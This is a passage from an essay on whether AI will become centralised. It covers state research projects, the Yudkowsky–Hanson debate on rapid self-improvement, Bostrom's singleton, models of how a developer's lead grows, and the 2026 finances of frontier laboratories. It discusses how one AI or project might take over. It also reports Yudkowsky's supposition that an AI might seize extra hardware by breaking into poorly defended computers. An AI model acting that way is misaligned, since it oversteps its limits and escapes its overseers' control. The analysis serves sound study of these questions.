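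Explanations of this kind can be circular, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a successful project was only catching up. Frey does not discuss the Fifth Generation project, but it is a fair test of his thesis because MITI announced beforehand that it was moving from catching up to leading. The result is what he would predict, but it is only one case, and MITI might have looked farsighted if it had happened to choose a technology that succeeded.

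The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, is much harder to reconcile with the thesis, because it was a centrally controlled state project at the frontier of physics and engineering and it succeeded. But its managers paid for several ways of producing bomb material at the same time, and for more than one bomb design, rather than committing to one technical direction. When tests in 1944 showed that the simpler design would not work with plutonium, the laboratory at Los Alamos reorganised around another design that was already under study.

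A project is more likely to succeed if it funds several routes to one invention than if it depends on several inventions at once. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may fail in 85% of what it attempts, so suppose that each research effort has an independent 15% chance of success. A project that needs three separate inventions then has a 0.15³, or about 0.3%, chance of success. A project that pays for three alternative routes and needs only one to work has a 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, chance. Strategic Computing was closer to the first case. The Manhattan Project also needed several inventions, but it had alternatives for the most doubtful ones. The wartime government was willing to pay for this expensive duplication.

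The bomb project also had a definite goal, one customer and no commercial substitute that might overtake it. Roland and Shiman think a central office could manage the Apollo moon landings because the components were already available or within reach.

ARPANET, the computer network that DARPA began in 1969 and from which the internet developed, succeeded under looser direction. DARPA paid for it, but its central technique, sending data in small packets, drew on work by Donald Davies in Britain and by Paul Baran. The contractor that built the network wanted to keep its code private, but DARPA insisted on making it available to others. DARPA had expected researchers to use the network mainly to share distant computers, but they preferred to email each other, and could do so without any change to a national plan. The same agency ran both ARPANET and Strategic Computing, so state funding alone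 cannot explain why ARPANET did so much better. The freedom researchers and users had to depart from the original purpose probably mattered more.

Frey extends his argument to AI, where he expects breakthroughs to come more from wider experimentation than from scale. Part of his evidence is out of date. He notes that language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on the test's first version. A large company can evidently make progress at the frontier, though Anthropic was competing with several others rather than following a central plan.

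Some people now propose the Manhattan Project as a model for a single government AI project. Such a project could avoid ICOT's hardware problem by buying chips that commercial customers already pay manufacturers to improve. It would have more difficulty setting a goal as definite as a working bomb, because experts disagree about what would count as AGI. Its managers would also need to keep funding rival methods after one seemed to be winning, which is hard to justify to a finance ministry when each attempt costs billions.

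## The argument that one self-improving system would take over, and its critics

An AI system that can do AI research may help its developer build a better system, which can then do the research faster. If this feedback became strong enough, a developer with a small lead could get far ahead of all its rivals, and AI would end up centralised without any investor or government having planned it. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

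Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, two researchers explain that some people use the term for any feedback from AI into AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no people. Recursive self-improvement in the first sense is already happening. Whether it centralises AI depends on how strong the feedback becomes and on what rivals can do in the meantime.

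### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a very rapid burst of self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought a single project, or even a single AI, could go through such a burst and overtake the rest of the world.

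Yudkowsky observed that human brains stay much the same while people use them to improve technology, whereas an AI that rewrote its own methods would be improving the thing that does the improving. He compared the difference to two ways of using the interest on a bond. An investor who spends it receives the same amount each year, so the total received grows linearly, while one who reinvests it gets compound growth. Yudkowsky argued that when an AI feeds its improvements back into itself, either they soon stop leading to further improvements or progress accelerates far beyond human speed. He thought a pace that people could comfortably follow was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

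The bond comparison doesn't show how fast any of this would happen. The same equation describes growth of 5% a year, which doubles a sum in about 14 years, and growth of 5% a day, which doubles it in two weeks. Yudkowsky accepted that he could not predict the path in numbers, but he pointed to several possible causes of a sudden jump. An AI might multiply its hardware within minutes by renting far more computers or breaking into poorly defended ones. He compared this to piling up uranium until a chain reaction starts, although each atom behaves as before. A modest change in design might also matter a great deal, since human and chimpanzee brains have similar anatomy but very different abilities.

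Yudkowsky also expected one system to beat many because he thought that a thousand scientists reading each other's papers could not combine their knowledge as well as one mind that had read everything, just as four chimpanzees together cannot match the intelligence of one human.

Hanson expected a more gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view as AI arriving rather like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention giving people a starting point for the next. In the debate he asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that planned to have a set of tools improve one another and to keep the results to itself until it could dominate most industries. He wrote that tools often improve one another in this way, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. Only three in human history had been large and sustained enough to substantially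 change the growth rate of the world economy.

Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, came closer to the UberTool plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

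Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem, because his tools left the thinking to people. Yudkowsky made a similar objection. Hanson had listed factors that determine how far the leading competitor gets ahead, such as how easily information leaks and whether earlier wins make later ones easier. Yudkowsky agreed with all of them but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work, which he thought partly explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. They disagreed mainly about how large each factor would be.

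One factor on Hanson's list was whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or on many small ones. If a developer has an even chance of making each of four equally valuable discoveries, it makes two on average, with a typical deviation of one, or 50% of the average. With 10,000 such discoveries, the average is 5,000 and the typical deviation is 50, or 1%, so luck alone can hardly give one developer a big lead over another.

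Real discoveries vary in value, and Hanson later used academic citations as a rough measure of how unevenly that value is spread. In any field, a few papers receive far more citations than the rest. But the unevenness is similar across fields, and he saw little sign that AI research was different. It is reasonable to start by assuming that AI research is typical, though citations don't measure the discoveries that companies keep secret.

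### Bostrom's question of timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A project with such a lead might use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a world government as well as an AI. Control over the use of AI would then be completely centralised, however many AI systems the singleton ran.

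Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff, in which AI rises from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the leading project's lead over the next. If the takeoff lasted days and the lead was several months, the leader would finish before anyone else had begun. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it together. A three-month lead would make the leader's system about 11% more capable than its nearest rival if capabilities grew by 50% a year, but about 8,000 times as capable if they doubled every week.

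The holder of such an advantage would also have to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But the early American arsenal was small, so the United States may never have had a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense.

### How a small lead grows or shrinks

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the strength of feedback as an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the technology gets 1% better. If the elasticity is below 1, the growth rate falls as the technology advances. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, growth accelerates even if the developer adds no staff or chips, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

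Progress in algorithms feeds back on itself in two ways, and the effects add up. It makes further progress easier or, more often, harder. It also makes AI more capable, which helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this second loop is the product of its steps. Suppose that past progress contributes 0.4, that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 2%, and that each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.4%. The total elasticity is then 0.4 + (2 × 0.4) = 1.2, and progress accelerates by itself.

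Cunningham and colleagues model AI progress as a whole, without competing firms, but the same condition determines what happens to one developer's lead. Suppose the leader's algorithms start at quality 1.1 and the follower's at 1.0. Each year, a developer at quality *x* adds 0.5 × *x*^*e* to that quality, where *e* is the elasticity.

| Elasticity *e* | Leader after 5 years | Follower after 5 years | Lead (10% at the start) |
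|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5% |
| 1 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 28.4 | 21.7 | 31% |

In each row the follower makes much the same improvements as the leader, a little later. The lead grows in the last row because later improvements are so much bigger that a short delay leaves the follower further behind.

Copying can offset this. If the follower also closes a quarter of the remaining gap at the end of each year, for example by hiring the leader's staff or studying its products, the lead after five years is 6% instead of 31%, with an elasticity of 1.5. But the lead starts to widen again in the sixth year, because the rate of copying is fixed while research keeps accelerating. The follower would have to copy faster and faster to stay close. AI might help it do that too, although a leader that saw the danger could publish less and guard its models more carefully.

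The supply of chips can erase a lead or make it last. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power for training. Better algorithms then stop helping once *A* reaches *T*, because the developer lacks the chips to exploit them. If both developers have *T* = 10, neither can exceed a capability of 100. If their algorithms improved as in the last row of the table, the leader would reach that ceiling in the fourth year and the follower would catch up in the fifth. If the leader had meanwhile doubled its chips, its ceiling would be 400. A chip shortage therefore helps a follower that can keep its share of the supply, but badly hurts one that is outbid. The formula exaggerates, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large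 training runs.

Acceleration can also stop after a spurt. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing that process needs, the run would still need half as much computing as before. The leader would then have to wait for progress on the other process, which would give the follower time to catch up. A leader might also get much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work, which would leave it well short of a decisive advantage.

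*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity, the point at which modelled growth becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, so the result is best read as a sign of very fast growth until some limit is reached. If the money for research comes from growth across the whole economy, the leading developer's rivals and suppliers benefit too. The loop favours one developer mainly when its own revenue pays for its next round of chips.

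### Many specialised systems instead of one

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler wrote that he thought superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many AI services working together, each with a limited task, than from a single agent. Some of these services could work on improving AI, so research might accelerate without any system improving itself. This is an argument against a single system more than against a single developer, since one company could own all the important services.

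Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a similar route to AGI in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper. They define AGI as AI that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that a network of agents reaches that level before any individual agent does. For example, a group of agents could produce a financial report even if none of them could do so alone. One agent might receive the request, send a second to find news and company filings, have a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, and then write up the results.

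Their economic argument is that the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Demand then supports many specialised agents, which can find and hire one another through common communication standards. If the cost of connecting them fell close to zero, the network could become much more capable quite suddenly, perhaps because someone introduced a better program for assigning the work. Distributed development could therefore also lead to a rapid takeoff, and people might not notice it at first.

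Digital agents can also exchange information much faster than people, which weakens Yudkowsky's comparison with a thousand scientists. But a company that runs thousands of copies of its own model has the same advantage. Tomašev and colleagues themselves note that the agents in a network may all be copies of one base model.

The case for specialists has probably weakened since the paper appeared. It cited a finding that most models could complete only software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's report on its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview describes an AI research problem on which the model beat people who had 40 hours. That is a different kind of test, and doing well on it doesn't make a model good at everything, but a customer has less need to combine several agents when one can do more of the job. Tomašev and colleagues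 reply that a specialised model may still be slightly cheaper even if general models become much cheaper. But a slight saving may not be worth the trouble of finding and connecting the right specialists.

### Does local knowledge still limit central planning?

Even a very capable system could not run an economy well without knowing what people want and what local conditions are. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central planning in 1945. A shopkeeper knows about surplus stock, half-empty lorries and the habits of regular customers. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words and soon out of date, so Hayek concluded that the people who have it should make the decisions.

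In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralised decision-making because it can turn unspoken local knowledge into data that a company can store and copy, and can process far more data than any human manager. Their example is Walmart, where managers at headquarters can learn from sales records what once only a local shopkeeper knew.

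They model a headquarters and two local managers, say of two cafes, who each decide how much effort to invest. Managers invest more when they expect a larger share of the proceeds, and that share depends partly on what they could earn without headquarters. Two numbers matter:

- λ is the factor by which the value of a manager's effort rises when headquarters coordinates both cafes. It is at least 1.
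- α is the share of the value of that effort, without this coordination, that a manager could obtain alone. It lies between 0 and 1.

The part of each manager's incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafes and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own them, so central ownership gives managers a stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. Under that condition central ownership is better overall, because headquarters also has at least as much reason to invest when it is the owner. To meet it with α = 0.2, coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60%.

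If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, local ownership is better however valuable coordination might have been, because headquarters gains nothing from owning a cafe it doesn't know how to run. Once AI makes that knowledge transferable, the earlier condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this.

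Bigger firms would still be far from a single planner. Walmart can centralise its own decisions and still compete with other retailers, and each retailer may buy AI from a different developer. Some local knowledge also exists only because someone had a reason to acquire it. A cafe manager may learn what the neighbourhood likes because she expects to profit from it. If headquarters can copy what she knows, the company may do better this year, but its managers may learn less in future. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that centralisation can weaken people's incentives to develop their skills. Whether this matters in the long run depends on how much AI can find out without them.

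Markets may also become worse at using dispersed knowledge if people leave their decisions to AI. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider agents that shop on people's behalf but understand their wishes imperfectly. In a large market, independent errors with no common bias cancel out and do little harm to prices. But if the agents systematically favour certain sellers, prices may stop reflecting what people want. Agents built on the same model could easily share such a bias. If one developer supplied all the agents, even a market with millions of buyers might lose some of the advantage that Hayek saw in markets. A central planner that used AI to guess what people wanted would have the same problem, and would have no independent prices to check its guesses against.

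### Evidence from AI-led research in 2026

AI companies now say that their own systems help them a great deal. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that its Claude models write 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it previewed the programming tool Claude Code. According to company figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

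These figures probably overstate the effect on research. Engineers can accept more code without making more discoveries, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. More direct evidence is mixed. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of Anthropic's comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging.

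Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three numbers, and the product must exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, on a scale based on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
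- The response of research effort to capability is unknown. To bring the product above 1, it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each extra point on the index.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity rose by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) − 1). That is below the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

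The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. METR's note assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates it cites is tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% average. That average may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points, it was about 19% per point. But researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model. If productivity counts in that proportion, a fourfold gain in people's work raises total research effort by only about 3% per point. The note calls its calibration very loose and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

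Anthropic's own finding of no sustained doubling in the pace of progress is easier to interpret, but it describes how fast progress has been, not how strong the feedback is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the two can differ. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one improvement of the same size in later systems. AI research could pass that point before anyone saw it accelerate, just as an epidemic can start to spread while cases are still few. A bigger budget, for example, can also speed up progress without raising the number above 1.

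Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Clark and the study's forecasters could both be right, because an AI might do all the research and still make progress no faster if new ideas became hard enough to find or chips ran short.

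So far, competition in AI has developed more as Hanson expected than as Yudkowsky did. No small project has overtaken the world with only a modest number of computers. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and companies need large numbers of customers and investors to pay for it. Anthropic and OpenAI both report growing use of AI in their research, and the leading laboratory has changed several times. When AI speeds up research at several companies at about the same time, it does little to put one ahead of the others. But Yudkowsky was right to expect that AI would take over much of the work of improving AI, and his scenario concerns a stage that the industry may not have reached.

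Cunningham and colleagues warn that, once progress accelerates, a small difference in skill between companies could grow into a large difference in power. To detect this early, outsiders would need to know whether the leading company gains more from AI systems that do research than its rivals do. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data even on how much of their research budgets companies spend on running such systems.

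## Why several commercial laboratories compete at the frontier

No AI developer has yet used its own systems to gain a large lead over the others, so the number of companies at the frontier still depends on how much they can earn from AI and how much they must spend to stay there. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that do much the same work, and each pays for research that partly duplicates the other's, which a single company could avoid. Several developers have nevertheless stayed at the frontier so far because the market has grown very quickly and investors have been willing to cover losses in the hope of much larger profits later.

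### What the companies earn and spend

Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI has put off its share sale until 2027, so most figures for it come from people who have seen what it tells investors. A run rate is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
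| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Revenue run rate, autumn 2026 | $81 billion | about $50 billion |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | $900.9 billion, some of it due as late as 2045 | about $750 billion by the end of the decade |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports Anthropic's quarterly results, Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) reports its run rate, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports its commitments. An unnamed person gave Bloomberg OpenAI's revenue figure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. OpenAI's loss figure comes from documents that the *Wall Street Journal* saw, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion*. The other two OpenAI figures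 also come from the *Journal*, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a commentary hostile to the company.

All the figures in the table are best treated as unaudited, since quarterly results are not normally audited, though Anthropic is legally liable for errors in its prospectus. OpenAI's last audited accounts, for 2025, leaked to the press. They showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

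Leaked revenue figures can be badly wrong. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. It turned out to be about $50 billion, apparently because the higher figure included money that belonged to OpenAI's partners. Anthropic also includes sales through cloud companies in its revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The gap between the two companies' revenues is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

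Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their hardware, so cloud companies do most of the capital spending on AI and recover it through long contracts. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year to September 2027. It may owe another $150–175 billion under agreements without a fixed price, which its total commitments exclude, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

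Anthropic has not published the cost of any single training run, so the best available measure of what it pays to stay at the frontier is its spending on computing for training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates this at $5.9 billion or more in the first half of 2026, or about $1 billion a month, which was at least 66% of the company's computing bill. Serving paying customers took at most 27%, down from 44% a year earlier. OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split much more evenly, so a large market share may save Anthropic more than would be expected from the OpenAI figures. Part of the difference could be temporary, because Anthropic has not had enough chips to meet demand.

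Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. On revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, that left about $10.8 billion. It made an operating loss of $693 million, so its remaining costs, mainly research, came to about $11.4 billion. Anthropic was therefore close to covering the cost of staying at the frontier, while OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue.

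### How many developers can share the market

In a Forethought paper on a single Western AGI project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that rising training costs will necessarily leave only one developer. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project could take half the revenue and still cover its costs. They expect economies of scale to reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one.

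Whether Anthropic's revenue covers its costs depends on which costs are counted. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was up to 2.7 times what it spent on computing for training, research and internal use. The ratio falls to 1.8 once the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing are included, and below 1 once salaries and all other costs are included. Anthropic already had competitors, and a sole supplier might have earned more from the same research.

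A second developer does more than split the revenue, because competition also lowers prices. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described one form of this in 1838. In his model each firm decides how much to supply, and the price falls as the total supply rises. Suppose that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, that all firms have the same costs, and that a monopolist would earn *M* before paying the fixed cost *F*. Each of *n* firms then earns

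4*M* / (*n* + 1)²

before its own fixed cost. With two firms, each earns 4*M*/9. Together they earn 8*M*/9, so competition has cost them a ninth of the monopoly profit. A second firm can pay its way if 4*M*/9 is at least *F*, which means that *M* must be at least 2.25*F*, slightly more than in Hadshar and Davidson's rule.

| Monopoly profit before fixed cost | Firms the market can carry | What each earns before fixed cost | What each would earn with one more firm |
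|---|---|---|---|
| 2*F* | 1 | 2*F* | 0.89*F* |
| 4*F* | 3 | *F* | 0.64*F* |
| 9*F* | 5 | *F* | 0.73*F* |

Each additional firm requires a larger increase in the market's value than the last. But a market worth only four times the cost of entry can support three developers rather than one.

Cournot's model predicts too many firms if customers regard the products as identical and every firm has capacity to spare. Each firm can then win all the customers by charging slightly less than its rivals, so prices fall until they just cover the cost of serving one more customer, leaving nothing towards the fixed cost. A company that foresees this will stay out of a market that already has a supplier, so there will be only one supplier even if *M* is a hundred times *F*.

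AI companies compete on price, but the industry is nowhere near this extreme. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026. Anthropic reduced the cost of a typical task by about 40% with one new model and said it had preserved its margins. The company could hardly keep 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs if its customers saw no difference between Claude and the alternatives.

The shortage of chips also limits price cuts, because a company gains little from attracting customers it cannot serve. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that first commit to capacity and then compete on price can reach exactly Cournot's result. AI developers order computing capacity years in advance, so Cournot's model may be a reasonable guide to their market while capacity is tight.

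Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build this into a formula for the price of AI services. It adds three parts:

- the basic cost of supplying a unit, such as electricity
- a congestion charge, κ/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the developer's capacity in use and κ is a constant
- a markup, 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the developer's market share

The congestion charge is 2κ when half the capacity is in use, 10κ at 90% and 20κ at 95%. All customers pay the price of the last, most congested unit, so the developer earns a margin on the other units that can help pay for research. Most of that margin would disappear if the supply of chips caught up with demand. The shortage makes hardware more expensive for everyone, but it may also be helping several developers survive by keeping price wars mild.

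### Why a larger market may not bring more developers

The fixed cost *F* has so far been taken as given, but AI developers choose how much to spend on research. The economist John Sutton examined the consequences of such choices in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). When a company can attract customers by spending more on research or advertising, a larger market makes that spending more worthwhile. Companies may then spend the extra revenue trying to outdo one another, so the market grows without making room for more of them. Sutton compared food and drink industries in six countries and found that larger markets could become much less concentrated where companies advertised little, but that a few companies could dominate even the largest markets where advertising was heavy.

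A simple model of competition between AI developers gives the same result. Suppose that customers pay developers a total of $90 billion a year after serving costs, and that each developer's share is proportional to its research spending raised to the power 1.5. A developer that spends twice as much as a rival then gets 2.8 times the rival's share. If each developer chooses the spending that maximises its own profit, two developers spend about $34 billion each and make a profit of about $11 billion each. Three spend $30 billion each and break even. With four, each would lose nearly $3 billion, so one would leave.

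If the market grew tenfold, to $900 billion, three developers would each spend $300 billion and still only break even, so the number of firms would not change. In Cournot's model with a constant *F*, by contrast, a tenfold increase from *M* = 9*F* to *M* = 90*F* raises the number of firms from five to 17.

In the contest, the number of developers the market can support depends on how strongly customers respond to extra research. If the exponent *e* that measures this response is above 1, the market can support at most *e*/(*e* − 1) developers, which is six for an exponent of 1.2, three for 1.5 and two for 2. Nobody has measured this exponent for AI. It would be low if customers had varied tastes or could not tell good models from slightly better ones, and high if everyone wanted the best AI programmer or scientist available.

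Anthropic's recent finances fit Sutton's account only in part. Its research costs rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but its revenue rose fourteenfold. Its total computing costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If spending had escalated as fast as the market grew, these costs would have risen as fast as revenue.

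The escalation may only be delayed, because Anthropic was still using capacity it had ordered 12 to 18 months earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than its run rate of $81 billion in November. Its revenue growth had slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

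A developer that does not step up its research could lose its position quickly. Zhang and Zhang simulate a market of four equal firms in which one stops its research, and its share falls from 25% to almost nothing within three years. They chose many of the simulation's numbers themselves, so the three years are not a forecast, but a real company faces similar pressure. Customers have less and less reason to pay for its models, even though the models do not get worse.

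### User data, chips and electricity

A developer with more customers could end up with a better model if it learns from how people use the one it has. Users of a popular model provide more corrections, ratings and examples of finished work. The developer can train on these, improve the model and attract still more users.

Zhang and Zhang try to find the point at which this feedback produces a monopoly. In their model a developer's stock of useful data, *D*, changes at the rate

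η*Q* − μ*D*,

where *Q* is the amount of use, η is how much useful data each unit of use provides, and μ is the rate at which old data lose their value. When the ratio η/μ is below about 1.5, a firm that starts with 10% more data than its rivals gradually loses the advantage. Above 1.5, the advantage grows until that firm has the whole market. If data lost value at a rate of 50% a year, for example, η would have to exceed 0.75.

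Zhang and Zhang set the ratio at 1.2, below the threshold, in their standard case. They chose this value rather than measuring it, so it is not evidence that the real market is safe from monopoly. The threshold of 1.5 comes from their simulation alone, and their algebra does not support it. The condition they derive for monopoly depends on η*Q*/(μ*D*), but η*Q* equals μ*D* when the stock of data is steady, so this quantity is always 1. With their own values for everything else, the condition holds whatever the value of η/μ, and the market should tip into monopoly even in the standard case. The model is useful for showing that data feedback could matter a great deal beyond some point, but it gives little idea where that point is.

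The history of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that general user data have not been decisive. OpenAI had the larger business for years and a very popular consumer product, yet Anthropic overtook it in revenue during 2026. Data from businesses that use AI to write software may still matter. Much of Anthropic's growth came from these customers, and a finished program can be better training material than a casual conversation because a computer can check whether it works.

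Access to hardware is a more immediate advantage. Anthropic told investors that it competes for computing with much richer companies, many of which own data centres, design chips and sell their own AI models. Most of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which helped turn an operating profit into a loss. A smaller developer might have had to turn customers away.

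Korinek and Vipra treat vertical integration, in which one company works at several stages of production, as a danger separate from economies of scale. A cloud company that also develops models could give its own developers the best chips or charge their rivals more. Anthropic's largest source of Nvidia chips is a contract worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which makes competing models. Once the contract's initial periods end, in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI could then withdraw capacity worth about $3.1 billion a month, although it would lose that income.

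Electricity can be scarce for the same reasons. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify this. Developers that can afford power stations may get electricity sooner than those that must wait for a grid connection.

Chip makers and cloud companies also have a reason to prevent a monopoly among AI developers. A chip maker with one large customer would have weak bargaining power, so it may prefer to divide scarce chips among several customers.

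### How rivals catch up and find money

Researchers carry knowledge from one developer to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it was the larger business. California, where both companies are based, makes it very difficult to stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who move are not allowed to take code or data, but they will remember which experiments failed, which can save the new employer a good deal of computing.

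Competitors can also learn from the leader's products. A new model shows them what is possible, and they can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. The leader may forbid this in its terms of use, but it cannot completely hide how its model behaves while selling access to millions of people. Developers that publish their models' weights give competitors another source of ideas.

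Catching up still costs tens of billions of dollars, which investors have so far supplied. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* reports that the company's market value reached $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

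Investors could give both companies these valuations while expecting only one to survive. Suppose they think the survivor will be worth $3 trillion in today's money and that Anthropic has a 60% chance of being the one. They would then value Anthropic at $1.8 trillion and OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, almost exactly the actual figures. As in the early years of digital platforms, investors may be paying for several companies because they do not know which will end up with a monopoly.

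It also makes sense for cloud companies to keep more than one AI developer in business, because a cloud company that relied on a single developer would have to accept that developer's terms. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft supply it with computing, resell Claude and compete with it. Microsoft is OpenAI's long-standing partner and received close to half of everything OpenAI spent in 2025, but it has also agreed to sell Anthropic at least $44.9 billion of computing.

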